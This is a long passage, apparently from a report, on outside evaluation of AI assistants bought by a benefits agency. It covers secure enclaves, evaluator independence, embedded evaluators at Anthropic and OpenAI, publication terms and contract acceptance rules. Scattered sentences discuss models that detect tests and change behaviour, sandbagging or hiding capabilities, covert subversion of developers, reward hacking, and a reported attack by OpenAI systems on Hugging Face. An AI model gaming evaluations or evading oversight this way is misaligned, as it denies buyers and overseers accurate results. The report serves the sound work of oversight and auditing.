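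An evaluator who mixes test questions into ordinary traffic, by contrast, has to send them slowly, from accounts that look like claimants' accounts. The method therefore suits an assistant already in service better than one whose vendor is still bidding. The agency receives about 4,600 messages in four weeks. If it added 1,000 test questions in that time, they would make up 18% of the traffic, and the vendor might notice. Spread over a year, they would make up less than 2%. Even if the vendor doesn't notice the questions, it will train on them if it trains on all its traffic, so the agency could not treat them as unseen afterwards.

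An evaluator can avoid both problems by running the model on its own machines, but it needs the model's weights, the numbers learned in training. Anyone can download the weights of an open model, so a bidder that builds on one could easily agree to this. Other vendors have strong reasons to refuse. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) puts the cost of training the most advanced models at tens of millions of dollars, and adds that governments and companies increasingly treat the security of weights as a matter of national security.

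### How an enclave identifies its software

A secure enclave is hardware that runs agreed software on encrypted data without letting the machine's operator read that data. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes how a vendor can load its model into an enclave and an evaluator can load its questions, without either seeing the other's. Trask and colleagues know of no outside evaluator that has received a leading vendor's unencrypted weights just to protect a test.

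The protection starts with secret numbers that the manufacturer builds into the chip. The chip derives a signing key from them, and the manufacturer publishes a certificate that lets anyone check the chip's signatures. Each time an enclave starts, the chip creates a temporary key and uses it to encrypt everything the enclave holds in memory. A technician who removed the memory and read it would find only scrambled data.

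Encryption would not protect the agency's questions if the software inside the enclave sent them to the vendor. Both sides need to know what that software is, so the chip signs a statement identifying it, called an attestation. As the machine starts, each layer of software calculates a hash of the next layer before handing over control, from the firmware through the operating system to the program that runs the test. The attestation contains these hashes and a public key that the enclave has just created. Only that enclave can read what the agency encrypts with the key.

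Before sending anything, each side checks that the signature traces back to the manufacturer's certificate. It also looks for a random number it has just supplied, since an old attestation replayed by an impostor would not contain it. It then compares the hashes with those of the software it expects.

A hash is informative only if someone can tell which software produced it. If the source code is public and always compiles to an identical file, anyone can rebuild the file and hash it. The agency could leave this to a specialist, and a single honest person who rebuilt the file and published a mismatch would expose a substitution. Nobody outside the chip maker can rebuild the lowest layers, such as the code inside the processor, so both sides have to trust Intel or AMD for those. Every customer gets the same version of that code, which stops the host from altering it to spy on one test.

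### Approving the code and releasing the result

Each side also brings its own code, parts of which may be trade secrets. Trask and colleagues let both sides black out those parts if the hidden code uses only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out of the enclave. This is possible because much of a model's code is basic arithmetic that public software libraries carry out. The vendor can hide how its model combines these operations, and a program checks that the hidden code does nothing else.

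For the agency, the whole procedure would have seven steps:

1. The agency and the vendor agree to run the test. The vendor prepares the model and the code that runs it, and the agency prepares its questions and the code that asks them.
2. One of them starts the enclave and pays for it. This gives it no special power except to switch the enclave off.
3. Each side requests an attestation and checks it.
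4. If their code has to fit together closely, they exchange mock versions, such as a dummy model and a few invented questions.
5. Each side uploads its real material in encrypted form, with any secret parts of the code blacked out.
6. Each side reads and approves the other's code.
7. The enclave runs the code and sends the result to whichever side they have agreed should receive it.

The approved code determines what leaves the enclave. If a computer can score the test, the output can be a single number. But here the agency's judges have to read the replies, so the enclave would encrypt them for the agency and send the vendor only "pass" or "fail". The agency would also have to change its draft clause, which requires testing through the claimants' web page. Instead, the vendor would load the assistant's instructions, documents and filters into the enclave along with the model.

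Claimants would also benefit, because bidders would not see their messages. Hospitals have a similar need to protect patient data. *Google Cloud & MLCommons launch secure MedPerf tests* (Mitchell, 2026) describes a service launched in August 2026 that tests medical AI on patient data without exposing the data or the model's code.

An enclave hides the test questions from the vendor, but the model still has to process them. The enclave therefore can't stop a model from detecting that it is being tested and changing its behaviour.

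### The Gemini pilots

Google announced both pilots, which used its small proprietary model Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, in August 2026. AVERI, a nonprofit institute that works on AI auditing, tested the model with prompts from AILuminate's reserve set, which no model had processed before. The prompts covered hazards such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. AVERI encrypted the prompts, decrypted the replies and had its own staff judge them. Singapore's AI safety institute ran the other pilot with private prompts designed to draw out content that would be harmful in Singapore. PySyft, software developed by the nonprofit OpenMined, managed the uploads and approvals. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* states that neither evaluator could see the model's weights and that Google could not see the prompts or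 the replies.

The pilots show that organisations will trust this arrangement with real secrets, but they are weaker evidence that the secrets were safe. Everyone who wrote the paper belongs to an organisation that took part, and they acknowledge several gaps.

The most serious limitation was that AVERI could not inspect all of Google's code or have it checked against the approved list. Gemini relies partly on Google's own functions, and replacing those would have taken too much engineering work. AVERI accepted this knowingly, but it had to trust that the uninspected code did not copy its prompts. Although the operating system's source code is open, outsiders also could not reproduce the exact system, because Google includes private signing keys when it builds each version.

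Google, the vendor under test, hosted the enclave, and its own service signed and verified the attestation. An enclave's guarantee holds unless the host and the chip maker work together to break it, and it is strongest when the host has no interest in the data. The agency could ask for a host and an attestation service that neither it nor the vendor owns.

Model size is another limit. The model ran on one Nvidia H100, a chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. Trask and colleagues note that leading models are growing beyond trillions of parameters (another word for weights). At one byte each, one trillion parameters would take up 1,000 gigabytes and need at least 13 such chips, with encrypted links between them. Newer hardware should help. Google Cloud says its secure computing service for Apple already uses enclaves on Nvidia's later Blackwell chips, although running that service is a different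 task from testing a leading model on another organisation's secret questions.

### What has improved since 2024

*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes an earlier pilot in which OpenMined worked with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (then the AI Safety Institute). Neither side risked a secret, because GPT-2, an old public model, stood in for Anthropic's models, and five rows of a public biology dataset stood in for the institute's questions. Preparing, approving and running the test took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on a call. Transferring the files, running the model and returning the results took only 1 minute and 11 seconds of that, so people accounted for about 96% of the time.

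In the 2024 pilot, the outside researcher could see the model's whole architecture. By 2026, the secrets were real and each side could hide parts of its code. The 2024 pilot was stronger in one respect, because the companies that verified the attestation, Microsoft and Nvidia, had not supplied the model. The main obstacle is still the human work, since lawyers have to write agreements and engineers have to review each other's code. The enclave slows computing by less than 5%.

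Running a model costs much more without a suitable graphics chip. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of a version of Llama 3.1 in an Amazon enclave with only ordinary processors. The model handled 1.84 tokens a second, compared with 202 on a graphics chip without an enclave, and 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 instead of $0.12. For the agency, 1,000 replies of 200 tokens would take about 30 hours and cost about $12. The greater problem is that the researchers had to compress the model to fit it into the enclave. The compressed model scored 51.4% on MMLU, a general knowledge test, compared with 58.9% for the uncompressed model, though part of the gap came from a shorter limit on how much text the compressed model could process. An agency that tested a compressed assistant might reject a good product, or approve one that behaves differently in service.

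In their design, the enclave publishes a signed record after each test that ties the result to hashes of the model, the questions and the testing code. The agency could copy this feature. If the evaluator required such a record for every run, a vendor could not test 27 versions and reveal only the best score.

Attackers have broken enclaves before, and Schnabl and colleagues cite several known kinds of attack, including side channels, which infer secret data from clues such as timing. Attestations help because they identify the firmware, so each side can refuse a machine with a known flaw. Running the test on several manufacturers' enclaves would let readers choose which attestation to trust, but a flaw in any one enclave could then leak both the model and the questions.

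Researchers are also working on methods that depend less on special hardware. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), an account of a meeting on how outsiders can verify AI systems, lists zero-knowledge proofs among them. With such a proof, a vendor could show that a reply came from a particular model without revealing the model. For language models, these proofs are still orders of magnitude slower than enclaves. The vendor running the model would also normally still see the questions.

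### Choosing a method

The choice depends mainly on what the buyer would lose if the vendor kept every question. For a low-stakes purchase, such as an assistant that answers staff questions about annual leave, the buyer should test through the vendor's interface, with a no-retention clause and questions the buyer will not reuse. Writing new questions would probably cost less than the legal work and code review for an enclave. This method is also good enough for the benefits agency's official set. For its scarce questions about ending a claim, the agency should ask bidders for an enclave or, if the model is open, a copy of it.

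A recurring public test should use an enclave if the model fits in one, because the organisers reuse questions and a single leak could distort every later round. For models that are too large, the organisers will have to rely on no-retention terms for now. They should retire the questions they send to those models and report the results separately.

Tests that involve dangerous content need the strictest arrangement. Suppose a government wants to know whether a model will help someone build a weapon, and its questions draw on classified research. Those questions would reach the vendor's computers even under a no-retention clause, and in ordinary traffic they would also be logged. Secrecy also protects the result. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) warns that a developer that knew the questions could train its model to behave safely only on them, or to hide what it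 can do. The government should run the model on its own secure machines if the vendor agrees. Otherwise it should use an enclave that the vendor does not host, inspect all the code and let only cleared staff read the replies. The Gemini pilots would not have met those conditions.

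## Choosing an outside evaluator and setting its terms

Hiding the questions from the vendor does not make a result trustworthy if the evaluator has a reason to pass the product. The evaluator may hope for later work from the vendor or need the vendor's permission to test the next model. The buyer can limit the vendor's influence by settling before the test who selects the evaluator, who pays it, what it may see and publish, and who decides disputes.

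### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Under New York City's hiring law, employers choose and pay the auditors who check their software for bias. Many other industries use the same arrangement, and the best evidence of its effect on auditors comes from factories in Gujarat, India. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year field experiment there with the state's pollution regulator.

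Gujarat required certain plants to hire an outside auditor every year to measure their emissions and report to the regulator. An auditor that reported a violation risked losing the client. The researchers took 473 plants and put about half of them, chosen at random, under new rules:

- The plant no longer chose its auditor, because the researchers assigned one at random.
- The auditor received a fixed fee from a central pool instead of a payment from the plant.
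- Independent technical teams repeated a random sample of each auditor's measurements. These repeat visits are called back-checks.
- In the second year, the auditor's pay also depended on how closely its readings matched the back-checks.

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the soot and dust in chimney smoke. Independent measurements showed that 59% did. The auditors' readings clustered just below the limit, which careless measurement would not explain. Under the new rules, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as within the limit. Some auditors worked under both sets of rules at once and reported more honestly under the new ones, so the improvement did not come only from replacing dishonest auditors.

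Plants under the new rules also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical spread between plants. The largest cuts came from the dirtiest plants, which faced the greatest risk of penalties from the regulator.

AI evaluators face the same conflict of interest, so similar rules should make them more honest too, but the size of the effect may be very different. The four changes were introduced together, and the fixed fee was higher than plants had usually paid, so the experiment cannot show what random assignment or central payment would achieve alone. Gujarat also had many auditors to draw from, whereas few organisations can test the most advanced AI models. Finally, the plants had a regulator that could punish them, but an honest report on an AI system may change little if the buyer has already decided to accept it.

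Back-checking should work better for the benefits agency than it did for Gujarat, because a second evaluator can mark the same saved replies, whereas smoke changes from hour to hour. Suppose an assistant gives 25 wrong replies to 1,000 questions, and the evaluator marks 13 of them as right, so the assistant passes with 12 errors. A second evaluator then re-marks 200 of the 988 accepted replies, chosen at random. This sample has about a 95% chance of including at least one of the 13 hidden errors, and a 77% chance of including two or more. Trained judges sometimes disagree about borderline replies, so one or two missed errors would justify re-marking the whole set but would not prove dishonesty.

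The agency would have to adapt random assignment, because if each bidder had a different evaluator, a bidder might win because it drew a lenient one. The agency should instead choose one evaluator by lot from a panel and have it test every bidder.

In the best-known recent arrangements, Anthropic and OpenAI let outside evaluators work inside their companies, but the companies chose the evaluators themselves rather than having them assigned at random. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, concludes that it is not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with similar ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit, that METR has too few staff, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it grants. Gyges wrote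 this in September 2026, before Anthropic published its terms, but those terms did not change who had selected METR.

### Who pays

FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult maths problems, shows how funding a test can give a vendor access to it. Epoch AI released it in November 2024, when leading models solved fewer than 2% of the problems. The next month OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 25%, and Epoch disclosed only then that OpenAI had funded the benchmark. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the creation and use of the FrontierMath benchmark* (2025) explains that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems, owned them, and had access to most of the problems and solutions. OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on them. Epoch's contract had prevented it from disclosing the partnership earlier, so some mathematicians who wrote problems did not know who was paying or who would see their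 work.

Nobody has shown that OpenAI trained on the problems. The public version of o3 scored about 10% when Epoch tested it in April 2025, but OpenAI may have used more computing power for its own test, and the two tests used different sets of problems. The funding arrangement still did damage, because outsiders could no longer tell an impressive result from a compromised one. Epoch then prepared about 50 problems whose solutions it would withhold from OpenAI, which makes a result harder to inflate. It also promised to tell contributors about industry funding and access before they took part, and to publish those facts, which lets readers discount a result but doesn't make it harder to inflate.

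A buyer should therefore ask what the evaluation's funder receives besides a report. If the benefits agency's vendor offered to pay for the test in return for "quality control" of the questions, it would see them before the test.

METR avoids taking payment from the companies it assesses, though they do give it access and free tokens for running their models. It relies on donations, has a conflict-of-interest policy, and promises to disclose any conflict it cannot remove. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a similar arrangement in which Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, takes no payment, while OpenAI covers computing costs and supplies equipment and desks.

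Free tokens are a smaller inducement than a fee, but an evaluator can also depend on access. Even an evaluator that refuses payment has a reason not to offend leading companies if its reputation rests on access to them, much as Gujarat's auditors had a reason not to offend their clients. A buyer can remove that reason with a contract that requires the vendor to admit whichever evaluator the buyer sends.

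Goodfire, a company that studies what happens inside AI models, is a harder case. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) cites a press report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. This suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but the possibility of a later sale would still be a conflict of interest in an ordinary audit. Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks much like contract work for OpenAI. That is a reasonable description, since the main audience for Goodfire's findings is OpenAI's own researchers. Contract work can make a model safer without giving the public an independent verdict.

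The simplest answer is for the agency to pay the evaluator directly, with a fixed fee that doesn't depend on the result. But the agency may also be biased, since officials who have spent two years preparing a purchase may not want to hear that every assistant failed. The evaluator should therefore send its report to the agency's audit office and the project team at the same time, so that nobody can ask for a more favourable draft first.

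### Minimum conditions for independence and competence

The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluation organisations, has published a standard called AEF-1 that covers evaluators' independence, their access and their openness about how they worked. Transluce's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* gives its full title as *Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*. Requirement 5.4 is that evaluators publish and follow a policy for disclosing the vulnerabilities they find. Transluce will use the standard to document the conditions of its work at OpenAI. The agency could ask every evaluator on its panel to do the same and to explain any condition it cannot meet. Evaluators wrote the standard for their own profession, so a buyer should read those explanations and not rely on an evaluator's claim to follow AEF-1.

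Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets similar criteria. Evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess and should not depend on it financially. They also need expertise, including an understanding of how tests can fail when a model only pretends to share its developers' aims. In Gujarat, too, independence would have been of little use if the auditors had not already known how to measure smoke.

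The July 2026 guidance from NAAIMES, the network of government evaluators, is more useful for judging competence because it concerns the quality of a test, whoever pays for it. The agency could ask each candidate for a past report and check whether it had defined the quality being measured before choosing the test, justified the number of cases, kept tuning separate from the final run, and compared any automatic scorer with human judges. An evaluator that had done none of this would be a poor choice even if it had no ties to the vendor.

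The evaluator also has to understand the whole product. In EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, Irene Solaiman, policy chief of the AI company Hugging Face, warns that testing only a model can miss the effect of the software around it. Better software can let a weaker model outperform a stronger one. An evaluator with long experience of language models may know little about the search index and filters that determine which benefit rule the agency's assistant reads.

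### What the evaluator may see

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) distinguishes four kinds of access. Each would let the agency's evaluator answer different questions.

| Access | What the evaluator can use | A question it could answer for the agency |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Questions and replies | How often is the assistant wrong? |
| Grey-box | Some internal signals, such as the probability of each token | Does the model find the hidden questions suspiciously familiar? |
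| White-box | The weights and the model's internal activity | Does the model internally treat a message as a test? |
| Outside-the-box | Documents, code, training data and the vendor's own test results | How many versions did the vendor try before submitting this one? |

Black-box access is enough to measure the error rate, but the agency needs the other kinds to find out why a result looks too good. Outside-the-box access is probably the best value for an ordinary purchase, because a vendor can hand over a record of its test runs without exposing its model.

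Companies that develop the most advanced models make claims that nobody could check from the models' replies alone. OpenAI has let outsiders test early versions of its models since GPT-4. Its *strengthening safety with external testing* describes how outside teams applied their own methods to such versions before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why testing the final version is insufficient: a model can do harm inside the company before release, many risks depend on the company's procedures as much as on the model, and a model may recognise the test. Apollo Research, which tests models for covert misbehaviour, adds that testing the final version could not have caught the problem behind a recent attack by OpenAI's systems on Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

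The agency can largely ignore the first reason because it is buying a finished product, but the other two still apply. A vendor that doesn't record which version it has installed could accidentally replace the tested assistant, and no number of test questions would reveal the missing records in advance.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) grades audits by how much confidence they justify. The lowest grade, AI Assurance Level 1, is a time-limited audit of particular systems and roughly matches the best current practice. Level 2 requires more access to the company's private information, and the paper proposes it as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. Level 4, the highest, requires continuous checking that would remain reliable even if the company tried to deceive its auditors. The upper levels need methods that nobody has fully developed. The agency's acceptance test is closest to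 Level 1, which is enough to judge whether an assistant meets a 2% limit but would not support a claim that the vendor never trains on claimants' messages.

### Working inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators ongoing, "employee-like" access. OpenAI's Sam Altman promised the same, but the two companies then announced very different arrangements.

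EconoTimes reports that six METR employees now work in Anthropic's offices, on company equipment, with access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams. Anthropic says it wants to be accountable to the public but cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. It therefore lets evaluators see the private information and publish their evidence and conclusions. Anthropic also works with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, but its other evaluators have less access than METR and more limited rights to publish.

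In November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations and gave each a defined subject. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes protocols for conflicts of interest, disputes, cooling-off periods and conversations with employees.

| Company and evaluator | What the evaluator examines | Extent |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and METR | How much AI speeds up Anthropic's research, and the related part of its risk report | Continuing access, with a first assessment of just over 11 weeks |
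| OpenAI and Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months |
| OpenAI and Goodfire | The internal activity of models during training | Work alongside OpenAI's researchers, with some findings published as it proceeds |
| OpenAI and METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | That run in the first phase, then probably a test of OpenAI's monitoring |
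| OpenAI and Transluce | Whether OpenAI's tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking | Six weeks from early December 2026, with a fuller assessment intended in 2027 |

Within those subjects, OpenAI's evaluators have considerable access. The extracts Mowshowitz quotes mention unreleased models, training data, monitoring records and meetings with the engineers responsible. METR can set its own priorities within the training run. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) divides its task into four questions: whether training rewards subversion, whether tests can provoke it, whether it happens when OpenAI uses its models internally, and whether the reasoning behind it could be detected.

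Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) recommends that evaluators try to verify or falsify specific safety claims by the developer, because a reader can then see what the developer asserted and whether the evidence supports it. This is a sensible way to scope an audit, but it leaves nobody responsible for finding problems outside the chosen claims. For example, an evaluator who looks only at one training run will not report a failure in another.

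Critics objected mainly to the limits on evaluators' access. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the evaluators seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Von Arx argued that employees help outsiders find their blind spots. Apollo Research must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with an employee the company has not approved. Transluce itself states that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme but concludes that it does not meet Altman's promise.

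OpenAI told NPR that no standards for such work exist yet, that it expects to deepen its relationships with evaluators, and that they can ask to speak to more employees. A company has good reasons to start small, since an outsider with broad access could accidentally leak a trade secret. The objection about employees still seems the strongest, because documents mainly show what a company chose to record, and an engineer who knows that a test was skipped may be the only source for that fact.

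The evaluators' right to report refusals partly answers the criticism. Transluce can ask for more access during its six weeks, and although OpenAI decides whether to grant it, Transluce will publish what it requested, what OpenAI declined and how this affected its conclusions. However, an evaluator can't report being refused access that it didn't know to request.

### What the evaluator may publish

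METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol, whose results depended on how METR counted cheating, had weaker terms. METR had signed a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the report. METR says that both sides informally understood the review to be a check for confidential information, and that METR changed no conclusion because of it. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on private information. METR therefore warned readers not to treat the report as formal oversight.

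An informal understanding works until the first seriously damaging finding, which is when the public most needs the report. The written agreement then determines what can be published. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes an earlier exercise with several companies in which METR prepared a private report for each company, the companies approved which private facts it could disclose, and METR wrote the public report.

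The October agreement with Anthropic goes further. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require METR to remove information in predefined categories. EconoTimes notes that Anthropic decides whether a passage falls into one of them. METR may disclose that Anthropic had information removed and whether its findings depended significantly on it.

OpenAI's November terms are similar in principle. Apollo Research, quoted by Mowshowitz, says that OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, even if that information is evidence for its conclusions, but may not ask for a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the removals affect what readers can judge. Two other restrictions are more troublesome.

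Under the first, Apollo cannot publish what employees say in these conversations unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. An employee may be mistaken or may be describing a plan that the company has dropped, which is a fair reason for the rule. But the rule also lets the company withhold confirmation of something true and embarrassing. Apollo may report that OpenAI declined to confirm a statement, which limits the damage, though it might not be able to say what the statement was.

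Transluce faces a stricter rule about models that OpenAI uses only internally. It will examine at least one, but it can publish results only about released models. The full findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. If the internal model behaved much worse than the released ones, the public report would not show it.

Evaluators may also have to wait before they publish. OpenAI can request a delay under its November agreements, and *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the principles OpenAI published in September include time to fix findings before publication. A delay makes sense for a security hole that criminals could use, but much less for an error rate, because users can protect themselves from an unreliable assistant only if they know about it.

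Transluce draws this distinction in its policy, separating security vulnerabilities from behavioural flaws, which include most problems with a model's conduct. A security vulnerability is a reproducible flaw that malicious users could soon use to cause concrete harm and for which a specific fix is feasible. Transluce tells the developer about these before the public, as security researchers usually do. Suppose the agency's evaluator finds a message that makes the assistant reveal another claimant's address. The vendor should hear about it at once, and the public after the vendor has fixed it. If the evaluator also finds that 3% of replies are wrong, the vendor has no good claim to a delay in publishing that finding.

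### Who settles a dispute

If Transluce disagrees with OpenAI about access or removed passages, it can go from its contact at the company to the executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee. If those steps fail, it can also go to the committee directly. The committee is independent of the executives but belongs to the foundation's board, so it is better placed to correct an overcautious lawyer than to settle a conflict between the public and OpenAI as a whole. METR's main remedy is publicity, because Anthropic has the right to decide whether information is confidential.

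An independent reviewer would be fairer in both cases. The reviewer who checks the agency's hidden questions could also decide which passages a vendor may remove from the public report. The agreement should set a deadline for each step, because otherwise a vendor could cause a long delay by disputing every paragraph.

### METR's first assessment of Anthropic

METR published its first assessment under the new arrangement on 5 November 2026. It covered how much AI was accelerating research at Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on computing, staffing, benchmark results and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic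 supplied free tokens.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but said it would not be surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3. One published part of the evidence was an index of benchmark results, which had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the index gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

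METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative for those conclusions. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, although some of the redacted material was hard to describe without revealing it.

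Anthropic's reason is plausible, since details of how a company speeds up its research would be valuable to competitors. But METR also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers on both sides were unsure how to combine it. This makes the redactions a greater loss to readers. A short summary would have served them almost as well if the evidence had clearly supported one conclusion. Because it was ambiguous, another expert might have reached a different conclusion, but outside experts can't see the evidence to judge it for themselves.

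The arrangement nevertheless produced information that the public would not otherwise have had. In August, Anthropic reported publicly that AI was making its research significantly faster, though not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the private version that METR could read. Its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered a factor above two plausible. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". Anthropic's public wording was accurate, but only readers of the private version could see how close the estimate was to two.

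METR also published a disagreement with Anthropic. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models of mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. Anthropic could not have welcomed that finding, so its publication is good evidence that the ban on vetoes had some force. However, one mild disagreement does not show how the agreement would survive a finding that threatened a major product.

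### What an ordinary buyer can copy

The benefits agency could not obtain most of this access. Its vendor may have built the assistant on another company's model, in which case the vendor cannot hand over the weights or training records even if it wants to. A donor-funded nonprofit would also be unlikely to send six people to examine a helpline. Journalists and legislators notice when METR reports that a leading company refused it access, but probably nobody will notice if a little-known testing firm reports the same about the agency's vendor.

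The agency has a different source of power, which is that it can decline to buy. It can make cooperation with the evaluator a condition of bidding and count an unexplained refusal against the bid. It can then write terms that borrow from Gujarat and from the AI companies' agreements:

1. The agency draws one evaluator by lot from a panel of qualified candidates, and that evaluator tests every bidder's assistant.
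2. The agency pays a fixed fee, whatever the result. The evaluator holds no stake in any bidder and does no work for one during the two years before or after the test.
3. The evaluator may see the assistant's instructions, documents, filters, version records and logs, and the results of every practice run. It lists each request that a vendor refuses.
4. The agency receives the full report. A vendor has ten working days to ask for removals from the public version, and may ask only for personal data, trade secrets and security flaws it has not yet fixed.
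5. Nobody may remove the error rates, the method, the number of detected cheating attempts or the list of refused requests.
6. The evaluator tells the vendor about a security flaw immediately and may publish it after 60 days, or sooner if the vendor has fixed it.
7. The independent reviewer decides disputes about access and removals within five working days.
8. A second evaluator re-marks 200 accepted replies from each bidder. If it finds more errors than honest disagreement would explain, it re-marks the whole set, and a dishonest evaluator loses its place on the panel.

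The periods are suggestions, but the agency should set them before it knows the results. Item 4 gives the agency an advantage over the readers of METR's assessment because, as the evaluator's client, it sees the evidence even where the public does not. The main result needs little secret evidence, since a vendor can hardly call the number of wrong replies to claimants a trade secret.

The back-checks would add little work. If three bidders each answer 1,000 questions and two judges spend a minute on each reply, marking takes 100 hours. Re-marking 600 replies at the same rate takes another 20. But the threat of losing future work has to outweigh whatever a vendor could offer. Suppose a place on the panel is worth £100,000 in later fees and the agency has a 77% chance of catching an evaluator that hides 13 errors. Hiding them would then lose the evaluator about £77,000 on average, which should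 deter it from accepting a £50,000 consulting contract but not one worth £200,000. An agency that makes one purchase every five years cannot offer much future work. Several agencies sharing a panel could offer more, and they would find it easier to recruit enough evaluators to make the lottery worthwhile.

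## Acceptance testing in the contract

If an evaluator reports 28 wrong replies in 1,000, what the buyer can do about them depends on the contract. The buyer's options change most at acceptance, when it takes the product as satisfactory and owes the price. Before acceptance, the benefits agency can refuse the assistant, but refusal becomes slow and expensive once claimants rely on it.

### Inspection, rejection, cure and revocation

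Article 2 of the Uniform Commercial Code (UCC) sets the default rules for sales of goods in every US state except Louisiana. The buyer may inspect and test the goods before accepting or paying for them. If the goods fail to match the contract "in any respect", the buyer may reject them, provided it tells the seller within a reasonable time. The seller then has until the delivery date to cure the failure by delivering goods that match. It gets some extra time if it had good reason to expect the buyer to accept the first delivery.

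A buyer accepts goods by saying that they are satisfactory, failing to reject them in time, or treating them as its own. The buyer then owes the agreed price, has to prove any defect, and loses every remedy if it does not report the defect within a reasonable time. It can still revoke its acceptance and return the goods, but only if the defect substantially reduces their value to the buyer and the buyer had a good reason for accepting them, such as a defect that was hard to find or a promised repair that was never made.

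Under another UCC rule, a buyer that rejects goods without naming a particular defect may lose the right to rely on that defect later, if the seller could have cured it. This is a problem for hidden tests, because a vendor told only "fail" could argue that the agency had lost that right. The agency can answer this argument without revealing any questions if the contract defines the defect as an excessive error rate. In its notice of rejection, the agency would then state that the assistant gave 28 wrong replies and the contract allows 11.

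Courts have often applied Article 2 to packaged software, but less consistently to services that run on the vendor's computers, as most AI assistants do. A buyer should therefore write the rules it wants into the contract.

Federal purchases follow the Federal Acquisition Regulation instead. Its standard clause for commercial products and services, 52.212-4, lets the government test what a contractor offers and demand repair, replacement or repeated work at no extra charge. If that fails, the government can seek a lower price. After acceptance, it must act within a reasonable time and before the item's condition changes substantially, unless the defect caused the change. This last condition suits physical goods better than hosted models, because a vendor that updates its model after acceptance could argue that the item the government accepted no longer exists. The contract should state that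 the vendor's updates do not end the buyer's rights.

The EU's model contractual clauses for AI, first published in 2023 and revised in 2025, are voluntary terms that a public buyer attaches to its main contract. They mainly require the supplier to manage risks, document the system, make human oversight possible and meet accuracy levels that the parties set out in an annex. The clauses leave acceptance, payment and liability to the main contract. A buyer who attached them but added no terms on these matters would have a promised accuracy level but no agreed consequence if the supplier missed it.

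### Why ordinary software acceptance fits poorly

Buyers of ordinary software usually agree on a list of test scripts with the vendor, each with an input and an expected output. The vendor fixes whatever fails, and the buyer reruns those scripts and accepts the software when no serious fault remains. The method assumes that the same input always gives the same output and that the software stays the same until someone installs a new version.

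A language model's replies vary, so passing a rerun of a test script is weak evidence that the vendor has fixed a fault. Suppose the assistant gets a question about rent wrong one time in ten, and the wrong reply comes up during the test. If the vendor reruns the script without fixing anything, it still has a 90% chance of getting a correct reply.

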